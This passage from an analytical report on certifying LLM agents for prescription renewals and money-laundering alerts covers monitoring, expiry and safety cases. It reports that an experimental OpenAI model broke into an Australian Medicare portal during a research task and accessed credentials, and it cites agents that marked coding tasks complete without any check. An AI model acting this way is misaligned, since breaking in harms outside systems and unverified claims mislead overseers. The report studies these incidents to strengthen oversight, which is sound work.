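The physicians also based their judgement on information the agent had gathered. If that information omitted that a hospital had stopped the drug, the physician might not have known either, and the two could have agreed on an unsafe renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence about the agent's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the agent and the reviewers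 were missing the same facts.

Doctronic's own physicians produced the figures. The state has since started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate the data. It has also removed one drug from the list and tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care. Full review gave the state time to make these sensible changes before the agent could act alone.

### What the review requirement can establish

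A clean record for the first 250 patients would support the 1.2 percent limit calculated earlier. Extending it through the second phase, to 1,250 patients in total, would lower the limit to 0.24 percent, or about 1 in 420. Both limits are based on one renewal per patient.

Neither limit holds for each drug separately. Suppose 12 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner. Even if all 12 renewals were right, the failure rate for blood thinners could be as high as 22 percent. Becker's Hospital Review also reports a stricter rule of 250 reviews in each drug class, which would help. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so this rule would require at least 2,250 reviews. The agreement itself requires only 250 patients for the whole list.

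The published results also included proposed renewals that neither physician would have approved. If the results had come from 250 requests, the agent would have proposed about 180 renewals, including about five of this kind. Their true share could then be as high as almost 6 percent. A renewal was not necessarily unsafe just because a physician wanted more information, so the state would have to define a failure before it could calculate a meaningful limit.

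Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the physicians found some refusals overly cautious and that Doctronic can tune the system to approve more requests. This could help patients, but it would change the agent that the physicians had reviewed. Doctronic would need new evidence for the kinds of request that the agent would now approve instead of escalating.

The third phase offers much less protection to individual patients. If physicians review 5 percent of renewals at random, the agent will issue an average of 20 unsafe renewals by the time one appears in the sample. At 10 percent, the average is ten. If the physicians recognise only half of the unsafe renewals they review, both numbers double. A hospital should therefore review a larger share of renewals for dangerous drugs, even if this means checking fewer vitamin prescriptions.

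### Utah's second renewal agent

In October 2026, the state announced another renewal pilot, with August AI. Its agent is allowed to renew existing prescriptions for stable adults and checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs of suicide risk, according to Holland & Knight. Licensed prescribers again review renewals before patients receive them at first, then afterward in later phases.

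FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI ranks the roughly 148 drugs on its list by risk and will start with the safer ones. Utah also added clearer rules on liability, better connections to health records and outside evaluation. Starting with safer drugs limits the harm from early mistakes, but it does not make the agent safe to use for the later ones, because handling allergy tablets gives it little practice with the warning signs for blood thinners.

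The state is also considering what should come after the pilots. One option in its presentation to the board resembles a medical career, with federal evaluation of the AI's training, a state-monitored "digital residency", and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Another would rely on structured clinical trials. The state could combine the two by using trial results to decide whether an agent may leave its residency.

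### Live testing in finance

Banks have long compared new monitoring software with old by running both on the same transactions. American regulators encouraged this in a 2018 joint statement on innovation in fighting money laundering. They said that a pilot should not in itself lead to criticism, even if it failed, and that gaps it found would not necessarily lead to supervisory action. Without this assurance, a bank might avoid testing a better system because it feared finding out what the old one had missed.

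Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs AI Live Testing, a scheme that supports firms as they try out AI in real markets. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first to join. Taking part does not certify a firm's AI, but the scheme could produce the kind of evidence certification needs if firms published their error rates.

Published outcome data on agents in finance are scarce. The best-known result comes from HSBC, which used a Google system to detect possible money laundering. Google Cloud, which sells the system, reported in 2023 that it found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity, with about 60 percent fewer false alarms. The system is a statistical model that raises alerts, not an LLM agent that closes them. For LLM agents, the Vietnamese bank's silent run is useful because it exposed missed sanctions matches, but it was far too small to estimate an error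 rate.

No published trial appears to have compared an LLM agent with analysts on live money-laundering alerts. A bank could run one fairly safely by randomly assigning each alert either to an analyst working alone or to an analyst who sees the agent's recommendation. Experts would then recheck a sample without knowing which group each alert came from. This would show whether the cautious agent improves decisions. To test the freer agent, the bank could let it provisionally decide some alerts and have an analyst recheck each decision before any closure takes effect.

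Even the experts would sometimes be wrong, because banks rarely learn whether a suspicious customer was laundering money. The trial would therefore measure agreement with careful investigation rather than accuracy, though this is still a better standard than agreement with a hurried analyst.

### What a trial costs and what it alone can reveal

Randomised trials are expensive when the harm is rare. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

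n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Showing that an agent halves the rate of unsafe renewals from 2 percent to 1 percent takes about 2,300 patients in each group. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 in each. Clinics that together handle 4,000 requests a month would need about a year to enrol that many patients.

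Delay can also harm people. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. If the agent removed much of that difficulty, more people would die during the years spent waiting for a perfect trial. But quicker renewals will not help patients who cannot afford their drugs.

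Utah's pilot cannot yet settle this argument, because after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most outcome measurements for later phases, so it could reduce physicians' review before it knows whether patients miss fewer doses. The state would have had this evidence, with little added risk, if it had randomly assigned patients in the first phase to use either the agent, with a physician approving each renewal, or their clinic's normal process.

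The comparison would also capture effects that checks of individual renewals would miss. Patients who renew easily may take their drugs more regularly, or they may stop seeing their doctor. Each renewal could look correct while the patient's blood pressure slowly rises. Agreement with a physician measures neither effect, and without a comparison group the state could not tell whether the agent caused the change.

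A sensible trial would measure common outcomes, such as missed doses, waiting times and doctor visits, and leave very rare errors to large sets of targeted test cases. It would need a few thousand patients instead of tens of thousands. Even this may be excessive for an agent that only drafts renewals for approval, since reviewing every draft, with independent checks, should suffice. The cost of a trial is easier to justify before an agent starts issuing renewals that nobody reviews.

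### A new clinic or a new model

A good trial result may not hold elsewhere. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues note that most clinical trials of AI take place at a single centre with few patients. One of their interviewees said that systems built by record-keeping vendors work well on the vendor's own platform, but clinical work usually involves several platforms. A renewal agent tested in Utah relies on an American prescription network to check for a more recent dose, and it would lose that check in a country without such a network.

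Products that do the same job can also give different results. In the trial of note-writing software, physicians in the same health system saved time with one product but not clearly with the other. A certificate for one renewal agent should therefore not make it easier to approve a competitor's agent, even if the two look similar.

Model changes create a problem of timing. The Penda study tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, and a year-long trial of a renewal agent could end after the vendor has withdrawn the version it tested. A hospital does not have to repeat the whole trial if it can compare the two versions on the same cases. If they reach different decisions in a share d of cases, then

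error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + d

because the new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if their decisions differ. Suppose the versions differ on 120 of 10,000 past requests. On those requests, the error rate can have risen by at most 1.2 percentage points, and experts who check the 120 can find out whether it rose at all.

The comparison is reliable for an alert agent that reads a fixed file, if the bank allows for variation between runs. It is less reliable for the renewal agent, because a new model may ask different questions and receive different information. After a model change or a move to another clinic, the renewal agent should return to full review until physicians have checked enough new conversations to support the original claim.

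## Monitoring after certification and when a certificate lapses

A hospital or bank can return an agent to full review after a change only if it knows about the change. Some changes, such as a new tool, are easy to see, but others, such as a new money-laundering method, happen outside the institution. A certificate therefore needs an end date, a list of changes that end it sooner, and monitoring that can detect other changes.

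### How evidence goes out of date

Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent can drift outside its limits without anyone at the bank deciding to let it. The cause may be a new model version, more tools, different credentials or a change in the systems around the agent. Shajari (2026) adds in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that some agents revise their own instructions and memory as they work, so last month's tests covered a slightly different agent. Evidence can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. If new guidance lowers the safe dose of a drug for people with weak kidneys, an unchanged renewal agent will start mishandling requests it used to handle correctly.

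| What changes | Who knows first | How the hospital or bank could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The provider | Check the version, and rerun a fixed set of cases every day |
| Staff add a tool or widen a permission | The hospital or bank | Compare the live settings with the certified ones automatically |
| A clinic with sicker patients starts using the agent | The hospital | Compare the mix of requests with the mix in the tests |
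| Medical guidance changes | The body that issues it | Make someone responsible for updating the test answers |
| Launderers change tactics | The launderers | Add recently investigated cases to the tests |

Software can detect within minutes that an agent has gained wider permissions. But a bank may need months to learn of a new money laundering tactic, and the agent's certificate would look valid during that time.

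*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that occasional audits cannot keep up with agents and that software should test controls continuously, as companies already do in cybersecurity. The paper compares 13 frameworks for auditing AI and finds that they rely on documents and lack continuous monitoring. TAIP's own framework did well in the comparison, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the benchmark was built for the same paper. Continuous testing suits some claims better than others. Software can confirm every hour that the alert agent's credential is still read-only, but an expert has to decide whether the agent recommended the right outcome.

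### A certificate that lasts a month

Hsu and colleagues give the Agent Reliability Profile a fixed period of validity, which is one month in both of their worked examples. They add a list, in a form that software can read, of changes that void the Profile, changes that require partial retesting and changes that are only cosmetic. These changes would ordinarily void it:

- use in a new operating domain
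- a more consequential class of action
- the removal of a critical control
- new access or a new owner
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or surrounding software that can alter the behaviour the assessor tested

The last item is the hardest to apply because almost any model update could alter an agent's behaviour, and the bank cannot know whether it did without testing.

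In one of their examples, a bank uses an agent to sort out failed payments. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. The suspension withdraws the claim of reliability but not the agent's credentials, so people at the bank still have to decide whether to keep it running.

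Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option, in which the Profile lapses every few days unless someone confirms it with fresh information. This would limit the damage from an unnoticed change, but only if the owner checks the agent before confirming.

When agents are built on a shared platform, a material change to the platform voids the claim about the platform and every Profile that relies on it. At a bank like BNY, where thousands of employees build agents, one update could void thousands of Profiles. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to track which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one tool affects only the agents that use it.

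### Changes agreed in advance

Since 2022, American law has let medical device makers include a predetermined change control plan in their applications to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass and what risks the change could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

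For the renewal agent, a plan could cover moving to the next version of the same model. The maker would run the new version on enough expert-checked requests to support the original claim, and install it only if it passed. A plan for "any future model" would be too vague to assess. Letting the agent start patients on new drugs would change its intended use, so the maker would need to apply again.

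With such a plan, the maker and the regulator agree on the test before the update exists, when neither is under pressure to get a finished product into use. Under the Profile, a bank may have to work out what to retest after the vendor has released the new model. A certifier could combine the two by attaching a test and a pass mark to each foreseeable change on the Profile's list. However, a plan covers only changes that the maker controls. If the maker rents its model from another company, that company may change or withdraw it on its own schedule. The maker also doesn't control changes in the patients.

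### Permissions that shrink automatically

Neither arrangement by itself stops an agent. Shajari, an independent researcher, proposes software that adjusts an agent's permissions as the evidence changes. The software checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and applies to current conditions. It then grants only the permissions that the remaining evidence supports, up to a limit the responsible person or firm has chosen.

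Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed certain market conditions. In a severe disruption, those tests no longer apply, even though the agent has not changed. The software could then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or let the agent only recommend trades. The agent can regain its permissions when new or restored evidence supports them. Similarly, the renewal agent could lose permission to issue prescriptions whenever the feed of laboratory results fails, but keep permission to draft them.

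The software also has to check permissions at the moment of each action. Suppose it approves a trade and puts it in a queue, and the trading limit falls before the trade goes out. Without a second check, the trade would go through under the old limit. The same problem can arise with a prescription renewal waiting to go to the pharmacy.

Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules would prevent harm. The software also needs a signal that something is wrong, which it gets when a data feed fails but may not get when a money launderer uses a new method.

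Cutting an agent's permissions also gives people more work. In the earlier staffing example, the bank's review work would rise from 80 to 1,000 hours a day if the agent could no longer close alerts. The certificate should therefore specify how many cases the agent may take on after a cut and, for the renewal agent, who will help patients whose tablets are running out.

### What to log and what to recheck

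Anyone who investigates a suspected error has to reconstruct what the agent knew and did. For each case, the log should contain:

- the version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions
- the records and messages the agent read
- each tool call, and whether it succeeded
- the decision, the agent's confidence and any escalation
- what the reviewer changed
- anything that staff learn later, such as a hospital admission or a new alert on the same customer

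The log should separate what the agent reports from what happened. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 working sessions of programming agents. The agents marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code, but 186 of those tasks (58 percent) had no check between the edit and the claim. About 1 percent of the file changes that agents requested never took effect. Prescribing is different work, but when a renewal agent reports that it has sent a prescription, that is also only a claim until the pharmacy's system confirms it.

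Detailed logs can expose secrets. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 of the 45 sessions. Their prototype leaves out the content and links each entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint, which makes later tampering detectable. Leaving out the content protects secrets, but an expert cannot judge a closed alert without it, so a hospital or bank would have to keep the case files separately and restrict who can open them.

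Regular rechecks can show whether the error rate has risen, if the sample is large enough. Suppose the alert agent normally closes 1 percent of alerts wrongly, and experts who recognise every error recheck 300 closures a month. They should find about three errors. If the bank investigates whenever the experts find seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3 percent of months. If the error rate triples to 3 percent, the bank has about an 80 percent chance of noticing in the first month. But if the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the expected number of errors rises only from 0.3 to 0.9 a month, and the bank would probably not notice.

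The agent's decisions need to be rechecked because reports of harm can miss errors. Patients and their doctors may not connect a later illness with the agent. A bank may discover a wrongly closed alert only if the police ask about the customer or a later alert leads an analyst back to the case. Otherwise, it will keep counting the closure as correct. Whenever a bank confirms laundering, it should check whether the agent closed earlier alerts on the same customer. This will reveal some errors, but only random rechecks can find those that nobody outside the bank ever notices.

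### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 case, which did not involve a certified health agent, shows how long discovery and notification can take. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that an experimental model inside OpenAI was researching spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

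The dates up to 19 September come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the announcement.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
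| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The longest delay was between the breach and its discovery. OpenAI found the breach while searching billions of past runs, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The government's own systems had not detected it either. OpenAI evidently had the records, so keeping logs is of little use if nobody searches them.

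OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The need to check facts justifies caution about conclusions, but the agency could have taken the portal offline after an unconfirmed warning. Despite the extra time, the first message was inaccurate. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company later said that the model had accessed some.

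OpenAI's framework for public reports puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Delaying publication can be sensible while attackers could still use the same weakness, but that is no reason to delay a private warning. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

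The same delays could do more harm with a renewal agent. Suppose it issues 300 renewals a day, and an update raises the share of unsafe ones from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In the 54 days before discovery, it would issue about 162 unsafe renewals instead of 16. It would issue another 87 in the 29 days between discovery and the warning to the hospital.

When the breach happened, Australian law let the companies decide whether to report it. In November, the government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Many reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident. Such a deadline could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54.

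A certificate should therefore limit both how long a problem can go undiscovered and how long the vendor can take to report it. An assessor could test discovery time by making the agent attempt a harmless prohibited action and timing how long the monitoring team takes to notice. The vendor should warn the hospital or bank within a day if the danger may be continuing, name a contact who is always on duty, and send corrections as it learns more.

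### Strict or lenient expiry

Strict expiry takes a lot of expert time. A full test of the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals is unsafe takes about 250 hours of expert checking. Repeating it every month would take 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time experts for one deployment. A large hospital might have the staff for this, but a small clinic would not.

The cost of retesting also gives firms a reason to postpone updates, even if the older model makes more mistakes or is easier to trick. Some firms may describe a substantial update as cosmetic to avoid a retest. Firms can stay on an old version only until the provider withdraws it, and then all the firms still using it have to retest at about the same time.

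A lenient rule might keep a certificate valid for a year regardless of model updates. If the provider replaced the model after three months, then for the remaining nine months the certificate would describe an agent that no longer exists.

A reasonable compromise is to return the agent to full review temporarily, as already suggested for the renewal agent. After a model update, an alert agent at T3 would drop to T2, where an analyst approves every closure, until it passes retesting. This would let the firm install an urgent security fix at once, but the firm would still need enough analysts to review every closure. The approach therefore works best for planned updates or for agents that can temporarily take on fewer cases.

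### Testing a rule for partial retesting

Retesting only the affected parts would greatly reduce the work that strict expiry requires. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting. Shajari proposes recording which evidence depends on which component, so that a change triggers a review of only the relevant evidence. But people may not foresee every dependency. For example, a new prescribing tool comes with instructions that the model has to read. These might change how it interprets a patient's record, which a test of the prescribing step alone would miss.

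To validate a rule for partial retesting, researchers would need a collection of real changes to agents. For each change, they would run both the partial test that the rule prescribes and the full test, then calculate

missed harm rate = harmful changes that pass the partial test / all changes that the full test shows to be harmful

Showing that the partial test misses fewer than 5 percent of harmful changes would require 59 independent harmful changes, all of them caught. If one change in ten is harmful, finding 59 would mean running the full test on about 590 changes, so hospitals or banks would need to pool their results. Developers could reach 59 sooner by planting faults, but real faults may be harder to spot.

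The researchers would also have to repeat the full test on unchanged agents, because an agent's answers vary between runs and some apparent harm will be due to chance. They should fix the rule before they see any results, and report the rate separately for model updates, new tools and changes to instructions. They should also run the full test after a series of small updates, which could each look harmless but add up to a large change.

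No study of this kind appears to exist for LLM agents. Until one does, passing a partial retest could be enough to keep an agent at T2, but an agent at T3 should have to pass the full test again after any change that could affect its decisions.

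## Combining the evidence for one agent at one tier

Each kind of evidence supports only part of what a certificate claims. A test with a dummy case can show that the alert agent's credential stops it from closing cases, but the agent may still recommend the wrong outcome. An assessor therefore needs a way to combine the evidence. Engineers of other dangerous systems have long used safety cases for this.

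### Claims, arguments and defeaters

A safety case begins with a claim about a system in a stated use. An argument divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. For the cautious alert agent, the claim might be that an analyst decides every alert. This is true if the agent cannot close a case and analysts really examine its recommendations. The dummy case supports the first condition, and the bank's review logs support the second.

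Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, analysts might approve most recommendations within seconds. If the bank can show that those cases were trivial, the claim stands. Otherwise, the bank has to change the system, gather more evidence or claim less. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed and how serious it is, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

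*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative, risk-based and conformance arguments, among others. A bank could argue that the agent misses less money laundering than its analysts do, that the remaining risk is below a limit, or that the agent meets a published standard. A conformance argument is weak unless someone has shown that meeting the standard prevents harm.

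*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes an unfinished safety case for an AI agent that would write code for a fictional robotics company's products. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. The case allots half of the 1 in 10,000 to harm involving human malice, and a quarter (1 in 40,000) each to the agent's mistakes and its deliberate deception.

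The group listed 18 defeaters and left 17 unresolved, including that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. They then changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on its controls. A hospital could also use an incomplete case to decide what to test next. The group also point out that companies would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers do not currently supply.

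A safety case with many parts needs high confidence in each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be right. To be 95 percent confident in the whole, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A case with 20 such parts would need 99.7 percent confidence in each, which few people could justify. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim might lower the confidence needed in each part. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend that people outside the developer look for defeaters (reasons the case could be wrong), because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

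### Rating the certainty of the evidence

Medicine has a simpler way to judge evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one, as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Dantas and colleagues adapted it for their 2026 survey of research on agent safety. In their version, every claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four reasons for downgrading that applies.

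| Reason | When it applies | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Study limitations | The researchers release no code or test software, test only one model family, or do not report variation between runs | Released materials, fixed model versions, repeated runs |
| Inconsistency | Independent studies of the same claim conflict | Several laboratories running the same tasks |
| Indirectness | The test setting is simulated or narrow, and differs materially from real use | Tests in realistic working environments |
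| Imprecision | Only one study supports the claim, it has too few tasks, or it gives no confidence interval | Larger sets of tasks, with confidence intervals |

Dantas and colleagues rated nine claims, seven of them Very Low. One of the highest-rated claims is that no agent scores above 60 percent on a broad safety benchmark. It comes from a test of 16 agents with 2,000 cases, and they rated it Moderate because only one study supports it. They gave a Very Low rating to the finding that blocking unsafe actions leaves few tasks completed both safely and correctly. That finding also comes from one study, which covered only simulated customer-service transactions and gave no confidence interval.

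These ratings may be generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, where one downgrade is enough to reach Very Low, but Dantas and colleagues start at High because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They could not check whether researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. The 60 percent benchmark also dates from 2024, and the scheme does not separately lower a rating for outdated models.

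An assessor could still rate the evidence for one deployment in this way. Utah's finding that physicians agreed with 91 percent of proposed renewals would drop to Low, because it comes from one pilot and was published without a confidence interval. The rating would not be lowered for indirectness, since the patients and requests were real. But GRADE rates only how certain a figure is. An assessor could be highly certain that 5 percent of an agent's renewals are unsafe, which would be a good reason to refuse the certificate.

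### Three layers that depend on each other

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying three layers of checks separately. Under its contract, each layer delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The paper's example is a robot that visits residents of a care home, so the last column below is an illustration.

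| Layer | What it assumes | What it guarantees | For the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan matches the request and follows the rules | The drug is on the list, and the plan includes the safety questions |
| Operational | The plan passed the user layer | The agent acts only in conditions covered by its certification | The laboratory feed works, and the patient is within the operating domain |
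| Functional | Conditions are within those limits | Each action stays within its limits, or the system stops safely | The prescription sent has the approved drug, dose and quantity |

The argument for a minimum of three layers is that the necessary information becomes available at different times. Nobody can check the robot's corridor before it sets off, or its movements before it moves. The argument is less convincing for a renewal agent, which may read the patient's record before it makes a plan. Separating the checks is still useful, because an assessor can then find out which one failed.

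In their illustrative figures, the user, operational and functional layers succeed 95, 90 and 92 percent of the time. If failures were independent, the chance that all three succeed would be

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787

But the separate figures guarantee only

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

which is the result if no two layers ever fail on the same task. If their failures overlap as much as possible, the chance rises to 0.90. The correct calculation is

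P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers deliver their guarantees. The assessor therefore has to test each layer on cases that the earlier layers handled correctly. In the example, the later two layers do better on such cases, at 94 and 96 percent, and the result is 0.857.

Multiplying is more dangerous when one check is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If a second LLM reviews the alert agent's recommendations, both may find the same cases hard, and multiplying their separate error rates would then make the pair look safer than it is.

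Tests can share mistakes too. In *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, Britto (2026) warns that code, tests and evaluations built on the same model family may all repeat the same misreading. A safety case should therefore record which model wrote the test cases and which judged the answers.

One weak layer also limits the whole system. If the operational layer in the robot example falls to 75 percent, the guaranteed minimum drops from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers to 99 percent then increases the minimum only to 0.73. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for LLM agents, partly because each step in a run depends on earlier ones. The assessor would also have to estimate them again after a model update. The guarantees cover only safety, so a renewal agent that refused every patient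 could satisfy them.

### A case for the alert agent

In the tables below, "P" marks a requirement from a published proposal or agreement, and "I" marks an illustration. For the alert agent, the requirements marked "P" come from Hsu and colleagues.

| | Cautious form (T2) | Freer form (T3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent recommends outcomes on structuring and rapid-movement alerts, and an analyst decides each one (P). Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts end in a wrong decision (I). | The agent closes low-scoring alerts of the same kinds and escalates the rest (I). It wrongly closes fewer than 1 in 100 alerts on real laundering (I). |
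| Floors | It never attempts to close a case, file a report or contact a customer (P). It invents no facts, recognises cases outside its domain and handles customer data correctly (P). | The same floors, except that it may close permitted alerts (I). Software blocks closure after a sanctions match (I). It misses fewer than 1 in 100 required escalations of each type (I). |
| Evidence | Tests of the credential and of cases outside the domain (P). Review times, edits and rejections, with a sample of cases rechecked (P). | Also, tests of how long an analyst takes to gain control after a handover (P). 299 alerts on real laundering with none wrongly closed (I). 299 cases of each escalation type with none missed (I). |
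| Who produces it | The bank supplies logs, and an independent assessor runs the tests at the highest assurance level (P). | Also, outside experts recheck closures without seeing the agent's reasons (I). |
| What would defeat the claim | Analysts accept recommendations reflexively, or the credential allows prohibited actions (P). Analysts catch fewer real errors than planted ones (I). | The agent carries on after leaving its domain (P). Launderers learn which alerts it closes (I). The bank's confirmed cases omit laundering that its analysts missed (I). |

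Suppose the cautious agent is wrong in 2 percent of cases and analysts catch 60 percent of planted errors. The bank would expect 0.8 percent of alerts to end in a wrong decision, which is within the limit. But if analysts catch only 40 percent of the agent's real errors, the figure is 1.2 percent and the claim fails. Rechecking 300 decided alerts would not reliably distinguish the two catch rates, because the bank would expect to find 2.4 errors at the higher rate and 3.6 at the lower.

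A better response is to make the claim depend less on the analysts. If the bank can show that the agent itself is wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, the claim holds even if the analysts catch nothing, provided they add no errors. The bank would still want them to examine every case, but the claim would no longer depend on their catch rate, which is hard to measure.

### A case for the renewal agent

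The cautious renewal agent's case can take this approach from the start by applying its limit to the agent's proposals before a physician sees them. The published items come from Utah's agreements, the tests Ye and colleagues list for medical systems, and work by Hsu and colleagues.

| | Cautious form (T2) | Freer form (T3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent proposes renewals of listed drugs for up to 90 days, and a physician authorises each one (P). Fewer than 1 in 100 proposals are unsafe (I). | The agent issues renewals of lower-risk listed drugs and escalates unclear requests (I). Fewer than 1 in 1,000 issued renewals are unsafe (I). |
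| Floors | It starts no new drug, changes no dose and handles no controlled substance (P). | Also, it misses no "hard stops" (P). A conflicting dose on the prescription network always goes to a physician (P). Software blocks unlisted drugs (I). |
| Evidence | Tests that it finds the important facts in the records, and that each order matches the clinical intent (P). 299 proposals that experts judge safe, with none unsafe (I). | Also, 2,995 renewals the agent decided alone, with none unsafe (I). 299 cases of each danger that patients might describe, with none missed (I). A randomised comparison with the clinic's usual process (I). |
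| Who produces it | The vendor tests the tools, the clinic supplies records and approval logs, and physicians with no tie to the vendor judge safety (I). | Also, an independent research team runs the comparison (I). |
| What would defeat the claim | Physicians approve proposals reflexively (P). Neither the agent nor the experts can see the fact that should have stopped the drug (I). | A patient mentions fainting in words the agent misses (I). A model update changes the questions it asks (I). |

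Utah's published results do not yet support even the cautious claim. About 3 percent of the proposed renewals were not approved by either physician, and it is unclear how many of those were unsafe. To find out, experts would need fuller records than the agent had.

### What the freer forms still lack

Some of the extra evidence for the freer forms would take only time and money to collect. For example, experts could check 2,995 renewals that the agent decided while physicians were still reviewing everything. Other evidence is harder to get.

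| Extra evidence | Can an assessor get it now? |
|---|---|
| Severe harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals | Only with cases from many clinics, or if severe harm is possible in just a small, known group of requests |
| Recognition of danger in patients' own words | Yes for written test cases, but no published test has enough of them |
| The agent's error rate on laundering that nobody detected | No; banks can pool confirmed cases, but these still omit what every bank missed |
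| A safe limit on the time an analyst takes to gain control | The bank can measure the time, but nobody has validated a limit |
| A reliable rule for partial retesting after an update | No such study appears to exist |

The undetected laundering is the hardest of these because a larger sample would not solve the problem. A bank could plant simulated laundering patterns among its alerts, but the investigators designing them would know mostly the methods that somebody has already caught. The claim for the freer alert agent should therefore cover only known types of laundering.

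The renewal agent has a better prospect, because a clinic can follow patients and find out whether they missed doses or went to hospital.

### Should anyone certify these agents now?

A certificate might make people trust an agent more than the evidence justifies. A hospital manager may see "certified" and never read that the certificate covers only proposals for listed drugs. Analysts who know the alert agent is certified may check its work less carefully, which would undermine the claim that they decide every alert.

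A detailed safety case can also mislead. *Defeater Cards* notes that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an "illusion of rigor". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that AI-generated documents may look coherent even if nobody involved understands the system. Bensalem and colleagues warn that using their three-layer design before its open problems are solved could create false assurance.

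A narrow claim reduces the danger of misreading a certificate if the headline states the claim's limit. For example, "Recommends only; an analyst decides every alert" is harder to misread than "T2 certified". The certificate should also list the tests the agent failed and any unresolved defeaters, which are reasons the safety claim might be wrong. These lists help only people who read the certificate, so hospitals and banks should tell reviewers what the assessor did not test.

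Small institutions would find it harder to collect enough evidence. Suppose a bank gets 2,000 alerts a year and 5 percent concern real laundering. It would need about three years to collect 299 real cases, and would probably have changed the model several times by then. If large customers or regulators began to expect certificates, small banks and clinics might have to buy whichever agent a large vendor had already certified, or do without an agent.

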